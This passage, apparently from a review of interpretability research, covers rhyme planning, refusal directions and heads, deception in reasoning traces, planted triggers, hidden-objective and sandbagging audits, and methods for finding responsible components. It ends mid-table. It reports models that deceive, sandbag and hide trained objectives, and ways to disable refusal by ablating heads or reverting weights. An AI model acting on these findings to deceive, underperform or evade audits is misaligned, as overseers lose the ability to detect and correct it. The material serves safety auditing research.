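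Ranking by attention worked because the researchers knew where the rhyme information started and ended. It had to come from the last word of the first line, and the coarse search had already found where it went. Someone looking for a covert plan may not know which part of the prompt triggered it, and then couldn't use this ranking.

### The null result in the other models

In the other 13 models, patching the line break redirected few or no rhymes, even when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once. Five of the 14 models show the pattern.

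| Model | Rhymes redirected by patching the rhyme word | Rhymes redirected by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui conclude that every model except Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme word throughout. The null result means little for the smallest Qwen3 model, because patching the rhyme word didn't work there either. It is more informative for the larger models. Ma and Rui also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to predict the couplet's final word. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The activations at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore contain information about the rhyme, yet the models don't appear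 to use it.

The rhyme information at the line break may be a by-product of attention with no function, or it may be a spare copy. Patching the line break leaves the rhyme word intact, and every later token can still attend to that word. If either source is enough on its own (an OR arrangement), changing only the line break would have no effect. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, and Ma and Rui have no direct evidence of such a copy.

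The other test doesn't rule out planning ahead. The line break comes after the rhyme word and takes information from it, so patching the rhyme word in every layer also changes the line break. The first test changes only the line break, and neither test shows what the line break could do without the rhyme word.

The null result rules out some kinds of copy. The patch replaces the rhyme at the line break with a conflicting one rather than erasing it. If the model gave the line break and the rhyme word equal weight, some lines should have used the patched-in rhyme, but only 1% did in Qwen3-32B. The model could still have a copy that it uses only when it can't read the rhyme word.

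To test for that, a researcher would block attention from the second line's tokens to the rhyme word but not from the line break, and then patch the line break.

| Can the second line read the rhyme word? | Line break | Expected if the line break is unused | Expected if it holds a spare copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | clean | original rhyme | original rhyme |
| yes | corrupted | original rhyme | original rhyme |
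| no | clean | no reliable rhyme | original rhyme |
| no | corrupted | no reliable rhyme | new rhyme |

Ma and Rui's patch at the line break corresponds to the second row, where both hypotheses predict the same result. The two hypotheses predict different results only in the last two rows.

The closest published experiment is in an appendix to Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), *What's the Plan?*. They blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both, and measured how well the model rhymed and planned. It still did well with either one blocked, but badly with both blocked. The model could rhyme without access to the rhyme word only if another position had already copied it, so this is good evidence of redundancy. But they ran the test only on Gemma-3-27B, where patching had already shown that the line break matters. Ma and Rui don't report a joint test for the other 13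 models, so we don't know whether those models hold a spare copy.

The appendix also shows that the result depends on the kind of intervention. In Gemma-3-27B, patching in a different rhyme at the line break redirects about two-thirds of couplets, while cutting off the line break does little harm. A search using only ablation could have discarded the line break even in the one model where patching has a large effect.

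### Replications in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the position test from the Claude study on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The April version reported a replication because steering worked at a single position. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" at one token raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, and adding it elsewhere had no effect. A July correction identified that token as the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, rather than the line break. A feature at that position can raise a word's probability without any planning. Adding the feature at the line break had no effect.

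Those prompts left the model only the final word to write, so there was little to plan. In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the prompt ended at the line break and the models had to write the whole line. Steering there had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, it made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match. The number of redirected rhymes rose from 21 to 38, but the increase disappeared once Jacopin excluded lines that merely repeated the inserted word.

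A null result with transcoder features could mean the researcher picked the wrong features, so Jacopin also patched the line break's entire residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. This redirected the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of about 1.4%. The sample is much larger than Ma and Rui's, but this patch also leaves the rhyme word in place, so it can't detect a spare copy either. Jacopin describes the planning site as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted.

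Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and to the line break after such a word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not specifically to the line break after them. This is some evidence against a spare copy of the rhyme at the line break in Llama, though Llama could still store it there in another form.

### Does planning begin at one billion parameters?

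Maar and colleagues found evidence of implicit planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they call it universal. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found little backward planning in couplets. Both groups tested Qwen-3 14B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues count any use of the planned word in choosing earlier words as backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen require those earlier words to "license" the planned one, meaning that they make it fit. When Hanna and Ameisen steered a Qwen-3 model towards a new rhyme, the middle of the line did change, which would satisfy the looser definition. However, Maar and colleagues also define successful planning, which requires the earlier words to make the planned word more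 likely. That is close to Hanna and Ameisen's standard, so the rest of the disagreement must come from how the two groups tested for planning.

Maar and colleagues tested for forward planning by steering each model towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Steering at the rhyme word is weaker evidence of planning because it is similar to changing the word the model read. A model that attended back to the first line only at the end of the second would respond in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen traced a circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models that does roughly this. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

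The case for planning in small models therefore rests on the tests of backward planning, which differ in an important way.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| How they steer | average difference between activations on two rhymes | transcoder features for the sounds of two rhymes |
| Test of backward planning | remove the first line and the last word, then let the model fill in the last word | keep the first line, steer towards the new rhyme, and compare the original second line with the steered one |
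| Evidence they look for | the intended rhyme returns more often than chance | the new rhyme is more likely after the steered line |
| Result | above chance in all 23 models | about equally likely after either line |

With the first line removed, only the wording of the second can bring the rhyme back. A line that began "And stood for years, enduring every" might lead to "trick" even without "brick" above it. But the last few words alone may be enough to produce the rhyme, so a score above chance doesn't show that the model planned the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's test could instead hide a modest contribution from the wording, because steering supplies a strong rhyme signal whichever line the model sees. Their method of finding rhyme features also misses a fair number of them.

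Both sets of results would make sense if these models planned a few words ahead rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence of this. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the phrase leading up to it, such as "night" before "in the night". When they added such features while models continued simple children's stories, the larger models more often produced whole phrases that fitted the word, though this depended on how strongly the features were added.

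The plans may also be less specific than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues tried steering towards "light" or "night", which rhyme. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller change than steering from one rhyme to another produced. A search for a planned word might therefore find nothing if the model has planned only the rhyming sound.

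### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning on simpler tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". All the Qwen-3 models usually got "a" right, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models computed the correct number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

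The 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant" before it wrote the article "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. Hanna and Ameisen also held all other features fixed to check whether the noun features raise the score of "an" directly. The effects became much weaker, so the noun features act largely through other features, such as those that promote "an".

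None of these interventions had much effect when the right article was "a". The model seems to write "a" by default and to need the noun only when the article should be "an". Prompts that call for "a" would therefore make the planning features look unimportant, and averaging over both articles would make their effect look smaller.

Maar and colleagues also steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the article shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. This test is less specific, because the average difference between the two sets of questions may include the difference between "an" and "a" as well as between the nouns. They addressed a similar concern in a small experiment on Gemma-3-27B. When asked how many keys are left if four of seven are lost, the model should answer "are 3". After steering towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1"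 in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number and not just the verb. The effect was unusually large for this question, since steering produced "1" only 9% of the time across all such questions.

### How far ahead does the information reach?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations before it starts its output have in common with its activations later on. Activations contain too many numbers to compare directly, so they trained a separate network to compress each block of them into one of a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the earlier code $A$ and the later code $B$:

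$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other, and it rises as the two become more closely related. If each code has two equally likely values and the two always match, the mutual information is one bit.

How far ahead the early activations carried information depended on the task. They mainly shared information with the next step on artificial grammars, where the next token depends mostly on nearby ones, but with much later steps on path-finding problems. Training models to predict several tokens at once extended this range only slightly. The activations also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't go on to write, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had "habit" available as well as "rabbit".

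This method doesn't require choosing which heads to test, because it can cover whole blocks of layers and positions. But finding shared information doesn't show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Many of its future tokens can be predicted from its activations, even though it does no planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use mutual information only to compare cases within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. Their results are also averages over many prompts, so a monitor can't use them to determine whether a model is planning on a particular prompt.

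## Are other safety-relevant behaviours concentrated in a few components?

Redirecting a rhyme in Gemma-3-27B required intervening on five attention heads at once, and no single head had a measurable effect. Researchers have also looked inside models for refusal of harmful requests, deception, secret triggers and hidden objectives. Refusal has the most evidence, but the results are mixed. Removing one head has a large effect in one model, while removing any single head has no effect in another. Only a few studies locate the components behind deception or secret triggers, and audits for hidden objectives have mostly used methods that don't locate components.

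### One refusal direction or several?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues suggested that a single direction in a model's activations determines whether it refuses a request. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. A direction isn't a component, since many heads and MLPs can write along it. But if refusal depended on only one direction, a search for components would have a clear target.

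In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that control refusal. In all the models they tested, from three families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each control refusal, as do mixtures of them. Removing one direction often weakened another in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear and even perpendicular directions can interact there. They therefore also searched for directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and still found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing enough of these together affected refusal more than removing the average-difference direction did. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may remain undiscovered.

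A refusal direction may also represent something broader than a judgement about harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions a model can't answer. They used 213 sets of matched prompts on six models and examined the residual stream at the last prompt token in each layer. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. They differed most clearly in later layers. A search that contrasts refused with answered prompts could therefore find components that produce refusal in general and miss those that detect harm.

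### Which components write the direction?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the attention layers and MLPs that supply one refusal direction in each of four models. They measured how refusal changes when they suppress the direction in the outputs of a chosen set of components. They started with every component before the layer where the direction works best and greedily dropped the least important one from the set at each step. They stopped when dropping another would have lost too much of the effect.

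| Model | Components kept | Effect from those kept | Effect from the rest alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 35% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% | 18% |

Ten or more whole layers' worth of attention or MLP output is a lot to interpret, although Siu and colleagues call this sparse. In Qwen3-4B, the discarded components produce about a third of the effect on their own, so the search left out a partial substitute for the components it kept.

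Testing these components one at a time would have found almost nothing, because early in the search, leaving out any one component hardly changed the effect in any of the four models. Important components became visible only after the search had removed others that could substitute for them. On 55% to 73% of the steps, at least two components were about equally dispensable, so the choice of which to remove was arbitrary. When Siu and colleagues made those choices at random, 8 to 12 components in each model appeared in all four runs, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some.

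The kept components reproduce most of the change in behaviour but write only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from discarded components whose contributions were individually too small to be kept, as in the earlier example of a layer with 12 weak heads.

### How far can one head matter?

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched at a finer grain, scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time. They measured how much ablating each head changed the model's final activations across a set of harmful requests, which took six GPU hours. Generating full answers after every ablation would have taken an estimated 850 GPU hours.

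To find heads that work together, their algorithm ablates the highest-scoring head, rescores the others without it, adds the best of them to the group, and repeats, usually up to five heads. Rescoring can reveal a backup for a head already in the group, but it would find a redundant pair like b1 and c1 in the eight-head model only by chance.

Most heads had a negligible effect on refusal, but ablating the most influential one raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by about 60 percentage points. Ablating the best group of three raised it by about 70. Ablating larger groups raised it less, partly because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failure to answer.

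How strongly these figures support concentration depends on the kind of ablation. They come from forcing a head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. When Zhou and colleagues instead shrank the heads' outputs to almost nothing, groups chosen in the same way changed the result by only about two points or less, though heads chosen separately for each request had more effect. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads hardly overlapped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy hides the importance of some heads when their output is removed. Another possibility is that a head with evenly spread attention still writes to the residual stream and passes misleading information to later components. In either case, the model can still mostly refuse without the top head's output, so refusal doesn't happen only in that head.

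The choice of ablation may also explain an apparent conflict with *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which reports that zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal unchanged. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they shrank the outputs. Neither experiment tested MLPs.

Finding a head that matters for refusal doesn't show that safety training created its role. Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety-trained model's attention weights with those from before safety training, and the model stayed nearly as safe. Safety training may mainly have changed how other components use information that the heads had already learned to extract.

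Reports also differ on where in the model these components lie. The components that Siu and colleagues kept are between layers 4 and 18. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) places the most influential refusal heads in lower layers, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) selects MLP channels mostly from layers 1 to 6 and the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The studies used different models, units and scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Siu and colleagues searched only the components before one chosen layer, so they couldn't have found any near the output.

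*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of attention heads that make refusal less likely in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The effects of heads in the same layer could therefore cancel here too.

### Deception in written reasoning

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied deception that nobody asked for. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as bluffing at cards or selling a car with hidden defects. To find where a model commits to deceiving, they cut its written reasoning after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings.

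The search over sentences was coarse-to-fine because testing every sentence would have taken a lot of compute. A binary search finds a point where more than half of the continuations are deceptive, and further tests refine the interval where the deception rate jumps most. This works well if the rate is flat apart from one sharp rise, but it can miss a rise that later reverses.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that make the deceptive sentence more likely. They scored each head separately with attribution patching, then patched the highest-ranked heads together, using activations from an honest continuation of the same text. They kept the smallest group that at least halved the sentence's probability per token on a validation set of card games.

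| Model | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

On new card games, patching these heads lowered the probability by 45% to 75%. In the other four situations, it lowered the probability by 31% to 77%, while patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. This is good evidence that a small group of heads influences deceptive sentences in quite different settings. The group may be incomplete, though, because the researchers stopped adding heads once they had halved the probability, and a head that matters only in combination with others would have ranked too low to be included.

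The result also covers only part of the deception in the data. Merrill and Srivastava patched heads at sentences that raised the rate of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. Such sentences appear in 58% of deceptive traces from R1-Distill Qwen-7B but only 16% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, so the analysis mostly leaves out deception that builds up gradually. Their labels also don't establish intent. In a maze task, for example, any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

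The patching experiment measures the probability of a sentence, not what the model does afterwards. In a separate test on one model, briefly steering the selected heads towards honesty reduced deceptive endings from 63% to 52%. These results concern deception at a sentence in the written reasoning, so they don't show where a model would represent deception that it never writes down.

### Triggers planted in training

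A trigger is a phrase that changes a model's behaviour because someone planted the association during training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied harmless triggers in three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. The models learned this during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, so they are more realistic than models that learn a trigger in a short extra stage.

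Lasnier and colleagues patched one head at a time and measured the probability of the first French or German token. At most about ten heads stood out in each test. Three to six of the top ten heads for a trigger were also in the top ten for ordinary text in the same language, far more than chance would produce. Patching whole layers showed that the models detect the trigger within the first quarter of their depth.

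Ablating the shared heads together made German continuations much harder for the models to predict but made no significant difference to French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French may be a default because the training data contains so much of it. Whatever the reason, a head can carry the trigger's signal when patched in even if the resulting behaviour doesn't depend on that head.

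If harmful triggers also work through ordinary heads, looking for components that seem abnormal won't find them. Lasnier and colleagues leave that question open.

A trigger's location can also change. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating single heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced the success of planted triggers by 38% to 60%. After the researchers added new triggers, the critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4, so anyone relying on the earlier result would have looked in the wrong layer. Triggers also aren't always concentrated in a few heads. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied a trigger in a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words and found that the largest single-head effect was 0.03, compared with 0.90 for triggers in ordinary text models.

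### How auditors found hidden objectives

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored. Three teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later experiment in which AI agents solved the same task in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the system combined the findings of many agents.

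Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to the agents' success. One agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked whether it did. The agent didn't need to know which layers or heads produced the recommendations.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of text raised this to 58%, the best result. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others. These tools worked at fixed layers and didn't search for the components responsible for the behaviour.

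Sparse autoencoder features could still provide useful clues. With them, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, although it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. In another model, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't recognise that the model was writing code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem.

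*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Probes on activations showed promise, but auditors had trouble interpreting and validating them. Training the models on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance.

None of these audits shows whether a hidden objective is concentrated in a few components or spread across many. A coarse-to-fine search starts from a known behaviour, so an auditor can't begin one until they know roughly what the model is doing.

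### Why a missed component costs more here

A circuit that reproduces 87% of a model's performance on IOI is a useful explanation of how the model does the task. For safety, however, researchers often want to claim that a model has no hidden objective or trigger, and the unexplained part of the model could contain one.

How much a failed search should reassure them depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the model contains the mechanism, and $s$ the chance that the search finds it if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the mechanism exists despite an empty result is

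$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%. An empty result lowers $q$ to about 1% if the search finds nine in ten mechanisms ($s = 0.9$), but only to about 8% if it finds one in five ($s = 0.2$). Redundancy and interaction reduce $s$ without leaving any sign in the results, so researchers can't estimate $s$ from the search itself. They have to plant a behaviour in a test model and see whether the search finds it.

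### Are purpose-built test models too easy?

A planted behaviour gives a realistic estimate of $s$ only if it is as hard to find as a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it is. The paper compared the activations of 33 models, each trained further on a narrow subject, with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even on unrelated text. According to the paper, more varied training would probably leave weaker and more distributed signals. It recommends mixing unrelated data into the training of test models.

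Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit for this reason. Their results also varied widely with the training method. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A success rate from one kind of test model therefore can't be used as a general value for $s$.

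The evidence so far is discouraging for behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and asked agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change them. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The experiment tested explanations of behaviour, not searches for components, so it doesn't measure how widely natural behaviours are spread across components.

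Developers may also spread a behaviour out on purpose. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds safety concentrated in a few heads and proposes training that distributes it across more, so that an attack on a few heads does less damage. The added redundancy would also make the model's refusal harder to find by testing one head at a time.

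## Do searches that test components together find more?

Several methods test many components at once without trying every combination. On standard tasks, they have so far done only slightly better than careful one-at-a-time testing. These results may understate the methods' value, because finding a backup component rarely improves a search's standard score.

### Removing random sets of heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. They looked for the heads behind four skills (maths, coding, swearing and rhyming) in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, setting the outputs of five heads to zero cut accuracy on school maths problems by 60 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks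 fell by 1 point.

Compressed sensing is a technique from signal processing for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all of the numbers are close to zero. Here the numbers are the effects of the heads. Each measurement removes a random set of heads and records the model's accuracy, for example on 100 maths problems. If $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 when test $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, the method assumes that the accuracy in test $i$ is

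$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $x_j$ is the change from removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A hundred tests can't determine 1,024 unknown effects on their own. The method therefore adds a penalty for every effect that isn't zero, and over $M$ tests it looks for the values of $x$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|.$$

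The penalty sets most effects to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values are the ones the skill depends on.

If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of tests grows as $k \log(N/k)$. For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 times an unspecified constant. Doubling the number of heads in the model adds about 3.5 to the 27, whereas it doubles the number of tests needed to check every head separately.

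Bair and colleagues compared this with two ordinary searches on Llama 3.1 8B. The greedy search tests all 1,024 heads, removes the most important one, and repeats this on the remaining heads until it has removed five. The single pass tests every head once and takes the top five. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when each method's five heads were removed.

| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 tests) | Single pass (1,024 tests) | Random sets (100 or 200 tests) |
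|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Coding | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The greedy search beat the single pass on all four skills, by 3 to 28 points. These gaps probably reflect interactions between heads, because if effects simply added up, retesting the heads after each removal would give the same ranking. For maths, random sets did nearly as well as the greedy search with about a fiftieth of the tests. They closed most of the gap between the single pass and the greedy search for swearing, but none of it for rhyming.

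The five heads don't fully account for any skill. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so they describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. They also filtered out heads that many skills depend on, which they call universal heads. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B, head 1.29, lowered maths accuracy by 81 points, more than removing all five maths heads together, and often left the model repeating itself.

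The lists of heads also vary. With 100 tests, the method recovered on average half of the single pass's top two maths heads and a third of its top five. With 300 tests, it recovered two-thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the damage, so the others hardly affect the result. Earlier research independently found that these two heads tend to attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic problem, which is good evidence that they are part of the mechanism.

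Their claim that larger models concentrate skills in fewer heads is less well supported. The smallest Llama model lost less maths accuracy than the larger ones, which fits the claim, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more accuracy than the 14-billion-parameter one on both maths and coding.

### What random removal reveals about redundancy

Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise, but removing heads at random can still expose redundant ones. In the eight-head model, removing b1 lowers the score by 4 points only if c1 is also missing. If each test removes a share $\rho$ of the heads at random, c1 is missing in a share $\rho$ of the tests, so the regression gives b1 an average effect of $-4\rho$ instead of the zero found by removing b1 alone.

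The table shows this calculation for three arrangements, each worth 4 points. The last is the earlier example with heads p1, p2, q1 and q2, where either complete pair is enough.

| Arrangement | Loss from removing one head alone | Average loss, 10% of heads removed | Average loss, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head with one substitute | 0 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| One head with two substitutes | 0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
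| One head from two interchangeable pairs | 0 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Removing more heads makes redundancy easier to see, but a real model probably can't do the task with half its heads removed. When fewer heads are removed, a head with several substitutes has an average effect so small that the penalty is likely to set it to zero. Random removal therefore helps most when each head has only one or two substitutes.

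### Estimating the interactions themselves

A search can also try to measure interactions instead of averaging over them. *SPEX* (2025) does this by writing the model's score as a sum over combinations of inputs:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\, F(T).$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs that remain and $F(T)$ is the weight of combination $T$. Like the earlier expansion into effects and interactions, the sum has one term for every possible combination. To make this practical, the method assumes that only a few weights are large. It finds them by adapting an existing algorithm for such sums, which needed many changes because the original failed on every problem in the paper.

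One hundred inputs have about 79 million combinations of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX finds the important ones with roughly 20,000 runs of the model. The paper's own method is equally accurate with about a tenth as many runs, because it also assumes that if a combination of several inputs matters, some smaller combinations of the same inputs matter too.

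ProxySPEX removes random halves of the inputs, records the scores, and trains a set of decision trees to predict them. It then extracts the weights $F(T)$ from the trained trees. A decision tree splits the data on one input and then splits each branch on another, so it finds interactions easily when the first split already improves the prediction.

This assumption resembles the usual statistical form of heredity, which averages over the other inputs, so the redundant pair in the eight-head model is not a problem. The assumption would still fail for the three-input function that returns 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, because no single input or pair has any average effect. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirm that decision trees do poorly on interactions without this layered structure.

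Their evidence that real interactions are layered comes from model inputs, not components. For words in film reviews and parts of captioned images, they took the combinations with the largest weights and removed one member from each. Over 80% of these smaller combinations also had weights among the largest. This may not hold for attention heads.

The ProxySPEX paper includes one experiment on attention heads. It set random heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero and measured accuracy on questions about US history, working on one group of three layers at a time, at the start, middle and end of the model. With 5,000 removals per group, ProxySPEX chose which heads to keep better than a regression without interactions did. Interactions made up a larger share of the total in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. But the experiment can't detect that a head in layer 15 has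 a backup in layer 30, because it never removes heads from both groups together.

Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths. Their method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 tests, while ProxySPEX searched the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16 with 500. Removing the top five heads found by each search lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 41.1 and 41.9 points. They conclude that they don't need to model interactions for their purpose. That seems right for finding heads with large individual effects, and the three layers happened to include both dominant maths heads. The comparison provides little evidence about redundant heads, and they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth as many tests as its creators used.

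### Choosing all the connections at once

Learned masks avoid testing separate sets. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives every connection in the model a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Gradient descent, the procedure used to train models, adjusts all these numbers together to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping as few connections as possible. Rounding them to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. Whether the search keeps a connection therefore depends on which others it keeps, which a test of one connection alone cannot take into account.

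On four standard tasks in GPT-2 small, edge pruning found circuits that matched the model more closely than those from earlier methods. It scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger, where a circuit with 0.04% of the connections matched the full model's performance. It perfectly recovered the circuits of two models compiled with Tracr, though such models contain little of the interaction between components that makes real models difficult to analyze.

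Other studies mostly find that masks work better than rankings of individual scores. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned pruning gave much smaller circuits than a gradient ranking at every accuracy level tested. Finding good settings took a lot of computation, because the procedure uses 32 rounds of eight pruning runs each. *IBCircuit* (2026), another method that selects components jointly, matched the published IOI circuit more closely than the methods it was compared with, but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

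Older mask methods also need a new training run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing a random size limit at every training step. This produces a single ranking from which a researcher can take the top 10 or the top 1,000 components, using about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train separate masks. The method also works on weights. Resetting 1% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values before instruction tuning stopped it refusing requests, and the model kept its other abilities.

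Training a mask to preserve behaviour does not reward keeping a backup component like c1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train for the opposite goal. Their method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of components whose removal does the most damage. It starts with large sets, which are likely to include both a main component and its backup, and gradually shrinks them to find which members matter.

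JuntaLearner can also hold later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for a removal. In the IOI circuit, noising the backup heads does more damage than noising the Name Movers (0.74 against 0.14). The order reverses when the damage is averaged over tests that hold various later heads fixed (0.60 for the backups against 1.16 for the Name Movers). In the full search, however, holding every eligible head fixed lowered all of the method's scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved only how specific the circuits were to their task.

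The most direct evidence on whether testing components together finds more is a comparison of JuntaLearner with exact noising of one head at a time, on five tasks in each of three models. The scores give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Damage when the circuit is removed | Performance when only the circuit works | Damage to this task minus damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
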